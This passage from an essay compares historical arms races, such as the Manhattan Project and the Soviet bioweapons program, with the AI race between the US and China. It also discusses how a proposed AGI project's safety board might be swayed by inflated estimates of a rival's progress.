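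The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s. It built the largest biological weapons program in history partly because it assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, though President Nixon had already ended the American program.

In both American cases, a mistaken belief about a rival sped up a dangerous technology, and secrecy made the belief hard to check. But a race can be real, and American officials also made the opposite mistake when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came. In 1942, nobody in Washington could be sure what Germany had decided.

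The same dispute has begun over AI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay published the same day as the commission's 2024 report, argues that the commission called for a race on "threadbare evidence". Chinese companies do compete with American ones, and foreigners can download and test many of their models. Testing them cannot show whether the Chinese government has a secret program to build AGI, which would be the strongest reason for an American program.

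Hastings-Woodhouse would give the project its own division to track other countries' progress. But because its staff's jobs would depend on the rivalry, they could easily overestimate it. She would also limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, but admits that fear of a rival could affect how much risk its members accept. If officials told the board that China was three months from AGI, its members might allow a run they would otherwise stop, and they would have no mandate to question the estimate. Oppenheimer's panel was in a similar position in June 1945, when it took the Army's word that an invasion of Japan was inevitable.
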